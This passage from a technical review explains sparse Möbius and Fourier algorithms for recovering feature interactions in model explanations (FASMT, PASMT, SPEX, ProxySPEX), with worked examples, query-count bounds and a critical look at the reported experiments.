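*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that need no assumption about where the interactions lie. Both start with one bin that contains every possible interaction, split it by testing a group of features, discard any part that sums to zero, and keep splitting the rest. The example below uses the same four-feature function. A 1 means that the feature in that position is kept.

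| Kept set | Output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 7 | All coefficients together sum to 7 |
| 0011 | 0 | Every interaction contains feature 1 or 2 |
| 0111 | 5 | Interactions with 2 but not 1 sum to 5, so those with 1 sum to 2 |
| 0101 | 0 | Everything in the bin of 5 contains feature 3 |
| 0110 | 5 | Nothing in the bin of 5 contains feature 4, so {2, 3} has coefficient 5 |
| 1000 | 2 | Nothing in the bin of 2 contains features 2, 3 or 4, so {1} has coefficient 2 |

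Six of the sixteen possible queries identify both interactions. The second query accounts for most of the reduction, because its output of zero rules out {3}, {4} and {3, 4} together.

The Fully-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform, FASMT, applies this search to any number of features. It chooses its tests by generalized binary splitting, a group-testing procedure that Frank Hwang published in 1972. Within a bin, it always searches the interactions that contain no feature from the tested group before those that contain at least one. This order matters because a query returns the sum of all interactions that fit inside the kept set, including some from other bins. By the time FASMT reaches a bin, it has already found the interactions from other bins that could interfere, and it can subtract them. If the last query in the table had masked only feature 4, the output would have been 7, and subtracting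 the known 5 for {2, 3} would again have left 2.

At any depth of the search, at most s bins contain interactions, and generalized binary splitting isolates an interaction of up to d features in O(d log(n/d)) tests. FASMT therefore needs O(sd log(n/d)) queries. An earlier adaptive algorithm by Chris Wendler and colleagues (2021) needs O(sn) because it doesn't use the limit of d features per interaction. With n = 1,000 features and d = 5, d log₂(n/d) is about 38, far smaller than n.

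FASMT chooses each mask based on the previous output, so its queries can't run in parallel. The Partially-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform (PASMT) fixes the groups in advance and uses one per round to split all surviving bins. The groups form a d-disjunct design, meaning that for any d features and any other feature, at least one group contains the other feature and none of the d. Every feature outside an interaction of at most d features therefore appears in some group that contains none of the interaction's features, which rules that feature out. Such a design has O(d² log n) groups. Each surviving bin needs one query per round, and because the bins share the same groups, a simple system of linear equations separates their sums.

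Erginbas and colleagues state in their abstract that PASMT uses O(sd² log(n/d)) queries in O(d² log(n/d)) rounds. The theorem in the body has a slightly weaker bound, with log n in place of log(n/d). In both versions, the number of rounds does not depend on s.

For n = 100, d = 5 and s = 100, ignoring constants, FASMT needs about 2,200 sequential queries and PASMT needs about 10,800, in 108 rounds of 100. At 1.7 seconds per query, as in the attention-head study, FASMT would take about an hour. PASMT would take about three minutes on hardware that can run 100 queries at once. Erginbas and colleagues also describe a hybrid that uses PASMT to narrow each bin to a few candidate features and finishes with FASMT. It needs O(sd log n) queries, but the number of rounds grows in proportion to s, as with FASMT.

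The overlap between AND terms, which also caused problems for LASSO, means that random masking needs many masks, as an appendix to the same paper explains. To tell a set of d features from a subset with one fewer feature, we need a mask that keeps the subset and drops the extra feature. If each feature is kept with probability p, a random mask does this with probability p^(d−1) · (1 − p). A high p makes the two AND terms almost identical across the masks, and a low p makes the useful mask rare. The usual compressed-sensing guarantee requires p of about 0.16 or less. With p = 0.16 and d = 5, only about one mask in 1,800 separates the two sets, and the number of masks needed grows exponentially with d.

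### The fewest queries that could work

Erginbas and colleagues prove a lower bound by comparing the number of possible functions with the number of possible answers. Suppose that the function has s interactions of at most d features, and that every coefficient is a whole number from 1 to s. There are at least (n/d)^d possible sets of features, so naming the function takes at least s · d · log₂(n/d) bits. Each output is a sum of at most s coefficients, none larger than s, and is therefore a whole number between 0 and s². It carries at most 2 log₂ s + 1 bits. Any deterministic method thus needs at least

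s · d · log₂(n/d) / (2 log₂ s + 1)

queries in the worst case, which is sd log(n/d)/log s up to a constant. A method that works for arbitrary coefficients must also work for these whole numbers, so the bound applies to it as well.

For n = 100, d = 5 and s = 100, identifying one interaction among 79,375,496 candidate sets takes 26.2 bits, so identifying all 100 takes about 2,624 bits. Each output has 10,001 possible values and so provides at most 13.3 bits, which means no method can guarantee success with fewer than 198 queries. FASMT's query count exceeds this bound by a factor that grows only with log s. The bound allows for a method that uses several times fewer queries, but not for one whose query count is independent of the number of interactions.

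FASMT and PASMT also assume that no group of nonzero coefficients sums to zero. Otherwise, a bin could sum to zero without being empty. Suppose that "never" and "fails" each had a coefficient of −2 and the pair had +4 instead of +7. The full phrase would then score 0, and FASMT would stop after its first query and report no interactions. The assumption holds if all coefficients are positive, and it holds with probability 1 if they are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The proofs require it only for the bins that group tests can create. Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether any efficient algorithm can work without it.

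### Circuits and metabolic networks

To test FASMT on realistic interaction patterns, Erginbas and colleagues used hypergraphs, networks in which one edge can join more than two points. A query selects some of the points and returns the number of edges whose points were all selected. This count is a value function in which every edge is an AND term with coefficient 1.

Nine of the networks came from ISCAS-85, a standard collection of digital circuits. Their points are logic gates and input terminals, and each edge is a wire that connects one gate's output to all the gates it feeds. Another nine came from BiGG, a database of metabolic networks. Their points are chemical compounds, and each edge is a reaction that joins the compounds involved. The researchers dropped reactions that involved a fifth or more of a network's compounds.

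| Networks | Points (n) | Edges (s) | Largest edge (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 243–3,719 | 211–3,611 | 9–17 |
| Metabolic networks | 485–1,877 | 29–73 | 75–331 |

These problems are too large for any method that lists candidates. The largest circuit has more than 10⁴³ possible sets of 16 gates. A parity expansion would not help with the metabolic networks, because a single reaction among 331 compounds becomes 2³³¹ parity terms.

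The query budgets are still large for model explanation. The value of s · d · log₂(n/d) is about 454,000 for the largest circuit and about 31,000 for the metabolic network with the most compounds. Actual counts could be lower because d is the size of the largest edge and many edges are smaller. On random hypergraphs with edge weights between 1 and 2, the number of queries that FASMT and PASMT used grew with n, s and d as the theory predicts.

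All of these queries were simulated, with exact answers, and every edge had a positive weight, so cancellation could not occur. The experiments are a good test of the claim that interactions may overlap in complicated ways, but they don't test what happens when the answers are slightly wrong.

### Why the guarantees do not carry over to language models

A language model's outputs are only approximately sparse. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) write in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* that a trained network has a few salient interactions and many others with "almost zero effects". FASMT and PASMT discard a bin only when its sum is exactly zero, which will almost never happen with a language model's log-probabilities.

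Suppose the second query in the table above had returned 0.1 instead of 0. The algorithm would have kept splitting a bin that contains nothing of interest, and it would have reported small interactions among features 3 and 4. With 100 features, it would keep nearly every bin, and the search would be close to exhaustive.

Discarding bins whose sums fall below a threshold can fail because small coefficients can add up. If a bin holds ten million coefficients of size 0.001 with random signs, their sum will typically be about 3, which is larger than the coefficient of 2 in the example. A threshold high enough to discard that bin could also discard a real interaction. Two large coefficients of opposite sign can also nearly cancel, so that their bin is discarded even though they would satisfy the formal assumption. Opposite signs are common in language, as in "never fails".

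Möbius coefficients also accumulate the errors in the outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that if every output has independent random noise with variance σ², the estimated coefficient of a set T has noise of variance 2^|T| · σ². The standard deviation is therefore 5.7 times that of a single output for a set of five features, and 32 times for a set of ten. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) contains the same derivation for a network that evaluates board positions.

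"Noise" here mostly means irregular small effects that no short list of interactions describes, since a model run twice on the same masked input can return exactly the same number. The proof assumes these effects are independent, but they may not be, so the factor 2^|T| is only a guide to how errors scale. Some evidence from real networks is consistent with larger errors at higher orders. When Chen and colleagues extracted interactions from pairs of networks trained for the same task, the networks shared low-order interactions more often than high-order ones. Noise would produce this pattern, but so would real differences in what the networks had learned. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by fitting a small error term to each masked output, but their method uses the outputs for all 2ⁿ masks, so it doesn't help when queries are scarce.

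The noise-tolerant version of the 2024 algorithm also needs O(sd log n) queries. Its guarantee assumes that all nonzero coefficients have the same magnitude and that the noise enters after the small Möbius transform, as an independent error of the same variance in every bin. Kang and colleagues say that a minimum magnitude is enough in practice. The noise assumption is harder to meet, because the transform amplifies errors in the model's outputs. With seven groups, the bin for interactions that touch all of them combines 128 outputs, so its error has a standard deviation about 11 times that of one output. The number of bins must grow with s, so the worst bins become noisier as the number of interactions increases, whereas the theorem assumes the noise stays fixed.

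In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues report that the 2024 algorithm fails in practice for this reason, and they use parity terms instead. Erginbas and colleagues keep AND terms and list noise as an open problem. They suggest that group-testing designs that tolerate wrong answers might make PASMT robust, but they have not yet built such a version.

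## SPEX: finding interactions with error-correcting codes

SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which Kang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, searches for parity terms instead of AND terms. Like their earlier Möbius algorithm, it fixes all its masks in advance, sums many coefficients in bins, and never lists the candidate interactions. Masking a feature removes every AND term that contains it, but switching a feature between kept and masked only reverses the sign of the parity terms that contain it. SPEX uses these sign changes to identify which features belong to an interaction.

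### Adding coefficients together in bins

The basic procedure comes from signal processing. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a function of four features that has four nonzero Fourier coefficients: 2 for the set {2}, 4 for {2, 3}, 1 for {1, 3} and 1 for {1, 2, 3, 4}.

Suppose we always mask features 1 and 2 and query all four combinations of features 3 and 4. The output is 8 with nothing kept, −4 with feature 3 kept, 6 with feature 4 kept and −2 with both kept. Four outputs can't determine sixteen coefficients, but a small Fourier transform of the outputs gives four sums of coefficients, called bins. The bin for sets that contain feature 3 but not feature 4 is (8 + 4 + 6 + 2)/4 = 5, which is the coefficient of {2, 3} plus that of {1, 3}. These queries can't separate the two coefficients because the sets differ only in features 1 and 2, which stay masked. Engineers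 call this aliasing. A second family of queries, which varies features 1 and 2 and always masks 3 and 4, groups the coefficients into different sums.

| Which of the two varied features the set contains | Family that varies 3 and 4 | Family that varies 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2, from {2} | 0 |
| only the lower-numbered one | 5, from {2, 3} and {1, 3} | 1, from {1, 3} |
| only the higher-numbered one | 0 | 6, from {2} and {2, 3} |
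| both | 1, from {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1, from {1, 2, 3, 4} |

SPEX varies all the features in every family. It gives each feature a random label of b bits and makes one query for each of the 2ᵇ possible bit strings. Each query keeps the features whose labels have an odd number of 1s in common with its string. An interaction's bin is the sum of its members' labels, added bit by bit without carrying. CUBE builds its masks for pairs in much the same way, but it needs a different label for every feature. SPEX's labels can repeat, so the number of bins need not grow with n.

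With 100 features and b = 8, about 2⁹² sets share each of the 256 bins. This works only if nearly all of their coefficients are close to zero. If 100 coefficients are large, each lands in a bin with no other large coefficient about 68% of the time. With 16 bins, that would fall to about 0.2%. SPEX uses three families with independent labels, so only about 3% of the large coefficients share a bin with another large coefficient in all three.

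The algorithm can recover coefficients that share bins at first, because it subtracts those it has found and looks again. Li and colleagues prove that without noise, and with coefficients in random positions, three families are enough to recover all s coefficients with high probability if each family has at least 0.41 · s bins and s is not too large. By this rule, 256 bins per family would be enough for about 630 coefficients, and 16 would be enough for 39. These figures are rough because the result is asymptotic.

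Noise affects these bins much less than it affects Möbius bins. Each bin value averages 256 outputs, some with their signs flipped, so if the outputs have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the bin's error has standard deviation σ/16.

The many small Fourier coefficients also act as noise. Their squares add up to some share of f's variance, which random labels spread roughly evenly over the bins. If small coefficients account for 30% of the variance, each of the 256 bins receives about 0.12% of the variance, so an interaction that accounts for less than that is hard to detect.

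### Reading the members from changes of sign

To identify the interaction in a bin, SPEX repeats the whole family of queries with a shift, which flips a chosen group of features in every mask from kept to masked or vice versa. The shift multiplies a Fourier coefficient by −1 if its feature set contains an odd number of the flipped features, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

In the four-feature example, the bin with the value 2 changes to −2 when we flip feature 2 and stays at 2 when we flip any other single feature. Its interaction is therefore {2}, with a coefficient of 2. The bin with the value 5 becomes 3, −3, −5 and 5 when we flip features 1 to 4 separately. If this bin held a single coefficient, flipping a feature could change only its sign, so the change in size shows that the bin is mixed.

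Subtraction then separates the mixed bins. The second family has a bin with value 6 that contains {2}. Subtracting the known value of {2}, which is 2, leaves 4, and the sign changes show that this 4 belongs to {2, 3}. Subtracting it from the first family's bin with value 5 leaves 1, which belongs to {1, 3}. Coding theorists call this procedure peeling.

The example uses 40 queries for a function with only 16 masks, because each family needs one unshifted copy and four shifted ones. For larger inputs, the main inefficiency is the number of shifts. With one shift per feature, 100 features need 100 shifts, and the total number of queries grows in proportion to s · n. Li and colleagues give the same scaling as O(K log N), where K is the number of coefficients and N = 2ⁿ is the number of masks.

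Far fewer shifts are enough if every interaction is small. Suppose there are seven features, numbered in binary from 001 to 111, and every interaction is a single feature. One shift flips the features whose first digit is 1 (4, 5, 6 and 7), a second flips those whose second digit is 1 (2, 3, 6 and 7), and a third flips those whose third digit is 1 (1, 3, 5 and 7). If only the first and third shifts reverse the sign, the feature's number is 101, or 5. This takes three shifts instead of seven, and seven shifts would be enough for 100 features.

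This scheme fails for pairs. The pair {2, 7} produces the same signs as feature 5 alone, because the shift for the second digit flips the sign once for each member and the two flips cancel. Telling such sets apart requires more shifts, chosen so that every set of up to t features has its own pattern of signs. Kang and colleagues take these shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code named after Bose, Ray-Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem.

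### How the code finds the features

An error-correcting code adds check bits to a message. Each check bit records whether a particular group of message bits contains an odd number of 1s. If up to t of the received bits are wrong, a decoding algorithm can recover the original message and its check bits.

SPEX treats an interaction as a message of n bits, with a 1 for each member and a 0 for every other feature. Each shift flips the features in one check bit's group, so the sign of the bin reveals that check bit. For 100 features and t = 5, the code has 40 check bits. The shifts measure these check bits but not the message, so SPEX fills in 100 zeros for the message, as if the interaction had no members, and the decoder changes the zeros that should be 1s.

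For a pair, two of these zeros are wrong. If noise has also reversed three of the 40 signs, the string has five errors, and the decoder can still repair it. The general condition, which Kang and colleagues prove in an appendix, is

(number of wrong signs) + (order of the interaction) ≤ t.

With t = 5, the decoder tolerates four wrong signs for a single feature, three for a pair and none for an interaction of five features. It changes at most five bits, so it also cannot return a set of six or more features.

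High-order interactions are therefore the first to be lost as noise increases. Suppose the noise in each bin value is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation half the size of the coefficient. About 2.3% of the signs will be wrong. If the unshifted value has the right sign, the decoder recovers a single feature or a pair about 99% of the time, a set of four 77% of the time and a set of five 40% of the time. The surrogate may lack five-way interactions that the model relies on because their coefficients were too small relative to the noise to decode.

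SPEX improves on these odds by using the sizes of the values as well as their signs. A shifted value near zero gives little evidence about its sign, so the decoder also tries reversing the least certain signs. This technique, called Chase decoding, can succeed when more signs are wrong than the condition allows.

The full procedure for each bin is as follows.

1. Divide each shifted value by the unshifted one and record a 1 wherever the ratio is negative.
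2. Put n zeros in front of these bits and run the BCH decoder.
3. If the decoder returns a set of features, check that their labels lead to this bin. A wrong set passes this test by chance only once in 256 tries. Then check that the shifted values match the set's sign pattern, with a correlation above 0.9.
4. Undo the sign changes and average the shifted values to estimate the coefficient. If several families found the same set, combine their estimates.
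5. Subtract the coefficient from the set's bin in all three families and decode the affected bins again.

SPEX stops when no remaining bin passes the checks. It returns a list of sets and coefficients, which one can convert to AND terms, Shapley values or other scores. For 100 features, a round of decoding takes roughly a million arithmetic operations, ignoring constants, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run a language model.

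Most of these parts existed before SPEX. Scheibler, Haghighatshoar and Vetterli introduced binning and peeling for sparse parity expansions in *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013), where "Hadamard transform" is another name for the Fourier transform used here. Li and colleagues extended that algorithm to noisy outputs. In *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (2019), Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues gave the first algorithm that recovers functions with only low-order interactions from O(sd log n) queries. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (2020) reports that the known bound for algorithms of this kind rises by a factor of log(d log n) if such a function is only approximately sparse. That factor is about five for n = 100 and d = 5, ignoring constants.

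Kang and colleagues started from SPRIGHT, but the original algorithm failed on every problem they tried, so they added the BCH shifts, the Chase decoder and the repeated averaging. Their code is now part of SHAP-IQ, an open-source package for interaction scores, as Butler and colleagues note in their 2026 overview.

### The query budget

The number of queries is the number of families times the number of bins times the number of copies of each family, including the unshifted one. Kang and colleagues fix three families and t = 5. For 100 features and 256 bins, this gives 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries. With one shift per feature, it would be 3 × 256 × 101 = 77,568.

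| Features | Copies of each family | 16 bins (b = 4) | 64 bins (b = 6) | 256 bins (b = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 21 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 16,128 |
| 12–36 | 28 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 37–92 | 36 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 27,648 |
| 93–215 | 41 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 46 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 |
| 467–973 | 51 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
| 974–1,992 | 56 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

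The number of queries rises in steps with the number of features because BCH codes come in fixed sizes. A code with 40 check bits works for any number of features up to 215. Going from 100 features to 1,000 adds only 37% to the number of queries.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues say that SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features. That is about a third below the 31,488 in the SPEX paper, which is the exact count for the design used in its experiments. They don't explain their figure, but it may come from the shorthand formula 3 · 2ᵇ · t · log n, which gives 25,500 with base-2 logarithms and 17,700 with natural ones.

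SPEX can run all its queries in parallel, but it needs many of them. In the attention-head study, one query took 1.7 seconds, so 31,488 queries would take about 15 hours on a single graphics processor. The compressed sensing estimate was roughly 2,300 queries for 100 features and 100 coefficients, ignoring constants. Part of the difference comes from SPEX's spare bins. On HotpotQA inputs with 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX found an average of 73 coefficients. Each belongs to one bin per family, so together they occupy at most 219 of the 768 bins, but SPEX uses as many queries for each of the other bins as for each occupied one.

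### How faithful the surrogates are

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with 256 bins on 160 film reviews, 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 DROP questions, which require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. Every method had the same number of queries. The table shows the average R². The enumerated fit is Faith-Banzhaf at the highest order they could run.

| Input | Coefficients in the SPEX surrogate | SPEX | Better of LIME and Banzhaf | Enumerated fit |
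|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (d = 4) |
| 16–31 words | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (d = 3) |
| 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (d = 2) |
| 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| 512–1,013 words | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 | – |
| 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (d = 2) |
| 128–255 words | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 | – |
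| 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (d = 4) |
| 16–31 sentences | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (d = 3) |
| 32–63 sentences | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (d = 2) |
| 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

On the longest reviews, SPEX reached an R² of 0.71 with about 82 coefficients. LIME reached 0.59, and Banzhaf did no better even with more than a thousand weights. This is good evidence that a few interactions matter even in very long inputs. SPEX also led on HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, by 0.63 to 0.53.

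SPEX's advantage on the reviews is largest for medium lengths and shrinks as they get longer. The number of coefficients it finds also falls, from 370 to 82, even though longer reviews have more possible interactions. This is probably because a long review's effects are spread over many small coefficients, which no longer stand out when the number of bins stays at 256. If so, longer reviews would need more bins as well as more shifts, and the budget table understates how much the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows with length.

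Enumeration did slightly better than SPEX on some of the shorter inputs. On HotpotQA questions with 16 to 31 sentences, the third-order fit reached 0.72 and SPEX 0.67. The third-order fit has 4,992 weights for 31 sentences, so it can use thousands of small effects that SPEX, with about 96 coefficients, leaves out. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, SPEX beat even the fourth-order fit, probably because it can include interactions among five sentences.

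SPEX's R² on DROP shows no clear trend with passage length, going from 0.67 to 0.48 and back up to 0.55. With 100 questions spread over five length groups and no error bars, its lead of 0.48 over 0.44 on passages of 256 to 511 words could be due to chance. Its lead at 32 to 63 words, where it doubled the R² of the marginal methods, is much less likely to be due to chance.

SHAP scored far below zero on many of these inputs, including −17.31 on the longest reviews. As on the shorter inputs, this is a weak comparison, and it gets weaker with length. A random mask of a 1,500-word review keeps about 750 words, give or take about 20, which is far from the fully masked and intact reviews that the Shapley surrogate has to match. Suppose the model's score is 0 for the fully masked review, 4 for the intact one and about 3 for half-masked versions, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The Shapley surrogate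 predicts about 2 for the half-masked versions. Even if it tracked the variation among them perfectly, the constant error of 1 would give an R² of 1 − 1/0.0625 = −15. Adding a constant to the surrogate would remove this error. LIME and Banzhaf are therefore the fairer comparison, and Kang and colleagues say that SHAP's poor result is unsurprising.

They also used each method to pick the r features whose removal would change the output most, then removed them. For inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as second-order methods on film reviews and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs it beat the marginal methods. This test is more favourable to SHAP, because removing a few features from an intact input is close to the situation that Shapley values emphasize.

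### Do the interactions match the sentences people marked?

HotpotQA includes human annotations marking the sentences needed to answer each question, at most three in these examples. Kang and colleagues used them to check whether the interactions make sense to people. For each method, they took the ten strongest interactions, computed the share of each interaction's sentences that annotators had marked, and averaged the ten shares. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every query budget and came close to its best score with few queries, while the other two needed many more.

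In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three marked sentences. Third-order enumeration could not run at this length. There are 341,376 possible triples, so a chance match is very unlikely.

The average over ten interactions is weaker evidence because it gives full credit for a single marked sentence. A method could score well by listing the three marked sentences separately, without finding that they work together. The annotations also show which sentences a person needs, while the surrogate describes what the Llama model used. A match between them is reassuring, but a correct explanation would not match the annotations if the model had answered from memory or guessed from one sentence.

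### Where SPEX falls short

When queries are scarce, a linear fit can do as well as SPEX. Kang and colleagues reported that with 16 bins, a sixteenth of the full budget, SPEX often still beat the linear and second-order models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison with a LASSO over single features. They gave each method between 2 · n log₂ n and 8 · n log₂ n queries, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only near the top of this range. Even with the largest budget, it identified influential features better than the LASSO on film reviews but not on HotpotQA, DROP or captioned images. These results led them to develop ProxySPEX, which they report needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX.

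The small number of bins probably explains this. With 16 bins, almost every large coefficient shares its bin with others, and SPEX can decode only the few that are much larger than the rest of their bin. SPEX needs a complete set of queries for each shift before it can decode anything, whereas a regression can extract some information about every feature from every query, whatever the masks.

Kang and colleagues list several other limitations. They do not prove that the modified algorithm recovers the right coefficients, and leave the theory to future work. The SPRIGHT guarantee does not cover the modified algorithm, because Li and colleagues assume that coefficients fall in random positions and have equal magnitude, and that the noise in the outputs is independent and normally distributed. SPEX also fixes its masks in advance, so it cannot use extra queries to examine a promising interaction.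 If the model's Fourier expansion is not sparse, SPEX can fail because most bins then contain several coefficients of similar size. The user can detect this by checking R² on fresh masks, but only after running the full set of queries.

### Searching branch by branch

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, search for large Fourier coefficients more gradually. They want a small set of features that nearly determines a classifier's label across all inputs, not just one. They prove that the best set of a given size is the one whose subsets have the largest total of squared Fourier coefficients, so they first find the large coefficients, using an extension of Kushilevitz and Mansour's 1991 algorithm.

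The algorithm splits the candidate sets one feature at a time. It first separates the sets that contain feature 1 from those that do not, and estimates the sum of squared coefficients, or energy, in each branch. It discards any branch whose energy is below a threshold, splits the others by feature 2, and repeats this for each remaining feature. After the last feature, each surviving branch contains one set.

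The algorithm can estimate a branch's energy without knowing any of its coefficients. For sets that contain feature 1, it draws random values for the other features and queries the classifier on pairs of inputs that share those values. When each feature has two possible values, the energy is the average of the squared half-difference between the outputs with feature 1 on and off. If switching feature 1 never changes the output, the energy is zero and the search discards half of all possible sets at once.

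Because squares cannot cancel, this avoids a weakness of the adaptive Möbius algorithm FASMT, which can discard a bin when positive and negative coefficients in it cancel. For a classifier with outputs of −1 and 1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so if θ is the smallest coefficient the search must find, it keeps at most 4/θ² branches at any stage. SPEX has no guarantee comparable to this one, which requires neither a limit on the order of interactions nor random positions and still holds when small coefficients are not exactly zero.

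This requires a very large number of queries. Koriche and Bounia's formula is (2n + 1) · B · 64/θ⁴, where B is a factor of roughly 100 that controls the chance of failure. To find every coefficient that accounts for at least 1% of a classifier's energy, with 100 two-valued features and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15 billion queries. In experiments, they used only 1% of the prescribed samples and still had no failures in 600 runs on a noisy test function. Even 1% would be about 148 million queries here, which would take eight years at 1.7 seconds each. SPEX would use 31,488 queries, but it would not guarantee finding every such coefficient.

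The search adapts to what it finds, but all the branches at one stage can share a single batch of inputs, chosen without using earlier outputs. The queries could therefore run in parallel, as in SPEX. The two methods differ in the number of queries because the search has to estimate squared quantities from samples, precisely enough to rule out whole branches.

Koriche and Bounia compared their method with a greedy one that adds whichever single feature helps most at each step. On functions that depend on the parity of a hidden set, a feature helps only when it completes the set. Their method found the best explanation in all 130 runs, while the greedy method found it in 7 of the 120 runs where the set had at least two features. The difference was small on nine real tabular datasets with 8 to 20 features. Their method found the exact optimum in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211,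 but the greedy method's error was never more than 0.018 above the optimum. The greedy method also finished in a fraction of a second, while their method's spectral search took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features on the five datasets with times reported in the main text.

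## ProxySPEX: fitting a tree model to the masked outputs

ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, fits decision trees to the model's outputs under random masks. This avoids SPEX's fixed designs, and it avoids the regressions' long candidate lists because trees build up each interaction one feature at a time. The method works only if interactions with large effects usually contain interactions among fewer features that also have large effects.

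### Large interactions and their subsets

Butler and colleagues call this property hierarchy. The two-word example has it: the pair "never" and "fails" has a Fourier coefficient of 7/4, and each word alone has −3/4. To measure hierarchy in real models, they take the k largest Fourier coefficients and check whether the subsets of each feature set are also on the list. Their main measure, the direct subset rate, removes one feature at a time:

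DSR = (1/k) · Σ (share of the sets T∖{i}, for i in T, that are on the list), where the sum runs over all T on the list.

Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty set has no members to remove, so it counts as 1. Removing the only member of {1} or {2} leaves the empty set, which is on the list, so each also counts as 1. Removing feature 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing feature 1 leaves {3}, which is not, so the pair counts as 1/2. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

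An appendix adds two other measures. The staircase rate is the share of listed sets that one can build from the empty set by adding one feature at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. The strong hierarchy rate is the share of listed sets whose subsets are all on the list.

| Measure | Value for the four-set example | Result on two real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subset rate | 7/8 | above 80% |
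| Staircase rate | 1 | nearly 100% |
| Strong hierarchy rate | 3/4 | falls as k grows, but still favours hierarchy |

The two tasks used film reviews of 256 to 512 words and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 features. On each input, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until its surrogate reached an R² above 0.9, then computed the rates for lists of different lengths.

The measurement therefore covers only interactions that SPEX had already found, and SPEX loses high-order interactions first when the outputs are noisy. The R² threshold limits this problem, since the interactions SPEX missed account for less than a tenth of the variance. Another weakness is that the rates average over sets of every order, and a single feature counts as 1 whenever the empty set is on the list. If 150 of 200 listed sets were single features, the direct subset rate would be at least 75% even if no pair or triple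 had a listed subset. A rate computed only over sets of two or more features would be a better test.

The result also depends on the choice of expansion. The AND of five features has an equally large Fourier coefficient for every subset of the five, so it scores 1 on all three measures, but it has no hierarchy when expanded in AND terms. A high rate can therefore mean that the model relies on strict conjunctions, and it doesn't show that the smaller sets matter separately. This isn't a problem for ProxySPEX, which only needs the smaller sets to have Fourier coefficients it can find.

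Both models in this test were small encoders, a film-review classifier and an image-caption matcher. Butler and colleagues describe hierarchy as a property of large language models, but they did not measure it in the Llama models they used for question answering in other experiments. The evidence for hierarchy in the Llama models is indirect, because it comes from how well a method that relies on hierarchy works on them.

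### How a tree builds an interaction

A decision tree is a flowchart in which each branching point checks whether the mask keeps a particular feature, and each end point, or leaf, holds the prediction for every mask that reaches it. Fitting starts with all the queried masks, tries splitting them on each feature, and chooses the split that most reduces the squared error when the prediction for each group is its mean output. It then repeats this within each group.

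The Fourier coefficients determine how much each split reduces the variance. With many uniformly random masks, splitting first on feature i reduces it by F({i})². In the two-word example, f has a variance of 67/16, and splitting first on either word reduces it by 9/16. If the tree splits on "fails" first, the coefficient of "never" is F(never) + F(pair) = −3/4 + 7/4 = 1 among the masks that drop "fails" and F(never) − F(pair) = −5/2 among those that keep it. Splitting both halves on "never" then removes the remaining variance, which is the average of 1² and (−5/2)², or 58/16.

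The pair has the largest coefficient, but it affects the tree only after a split on one of its words. The first split is on "fails" because "fails" has an effect of its own. If both single-word coefficients were zero, splitting on either word would not reduce the error at the first step, so the procedure would not favor them over other features. The method therefore relies on hierarchy, meaning that the words in an important pair tend to have effects of their own.

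However, a single tree is a poor model of a sum of separate effects. In *Understanding and overcoming the statistical limitations of decision trees*, Abhineet Agarwal, one of the ProxySPEX researchers, describes a proof of a lower bound on the error of any tree fitted to a sum of a few features' separate effects. For example, if ten words each add a fixed amount to a review's score, one tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves to represent their sum exactly. With 1,300 masks, each leaf gets about one. Ten trees with one split each could represent the same function if their predictions were added together.

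Gradient boosting builds such a sum. It starts from the mean output, fits a small tree to the errors, and adds a fraction of that tree's prediction to the total. It then fits another tree to the remaining errors and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of trees. The fraction is called the learning rate. In the two-word example, with all four outputs available and a learning rate of 0.1, each tree removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about 0.5% is left after 50 trees. On real data, a small learning rate keeps any one tree from fitting too much noise but requires more trees.

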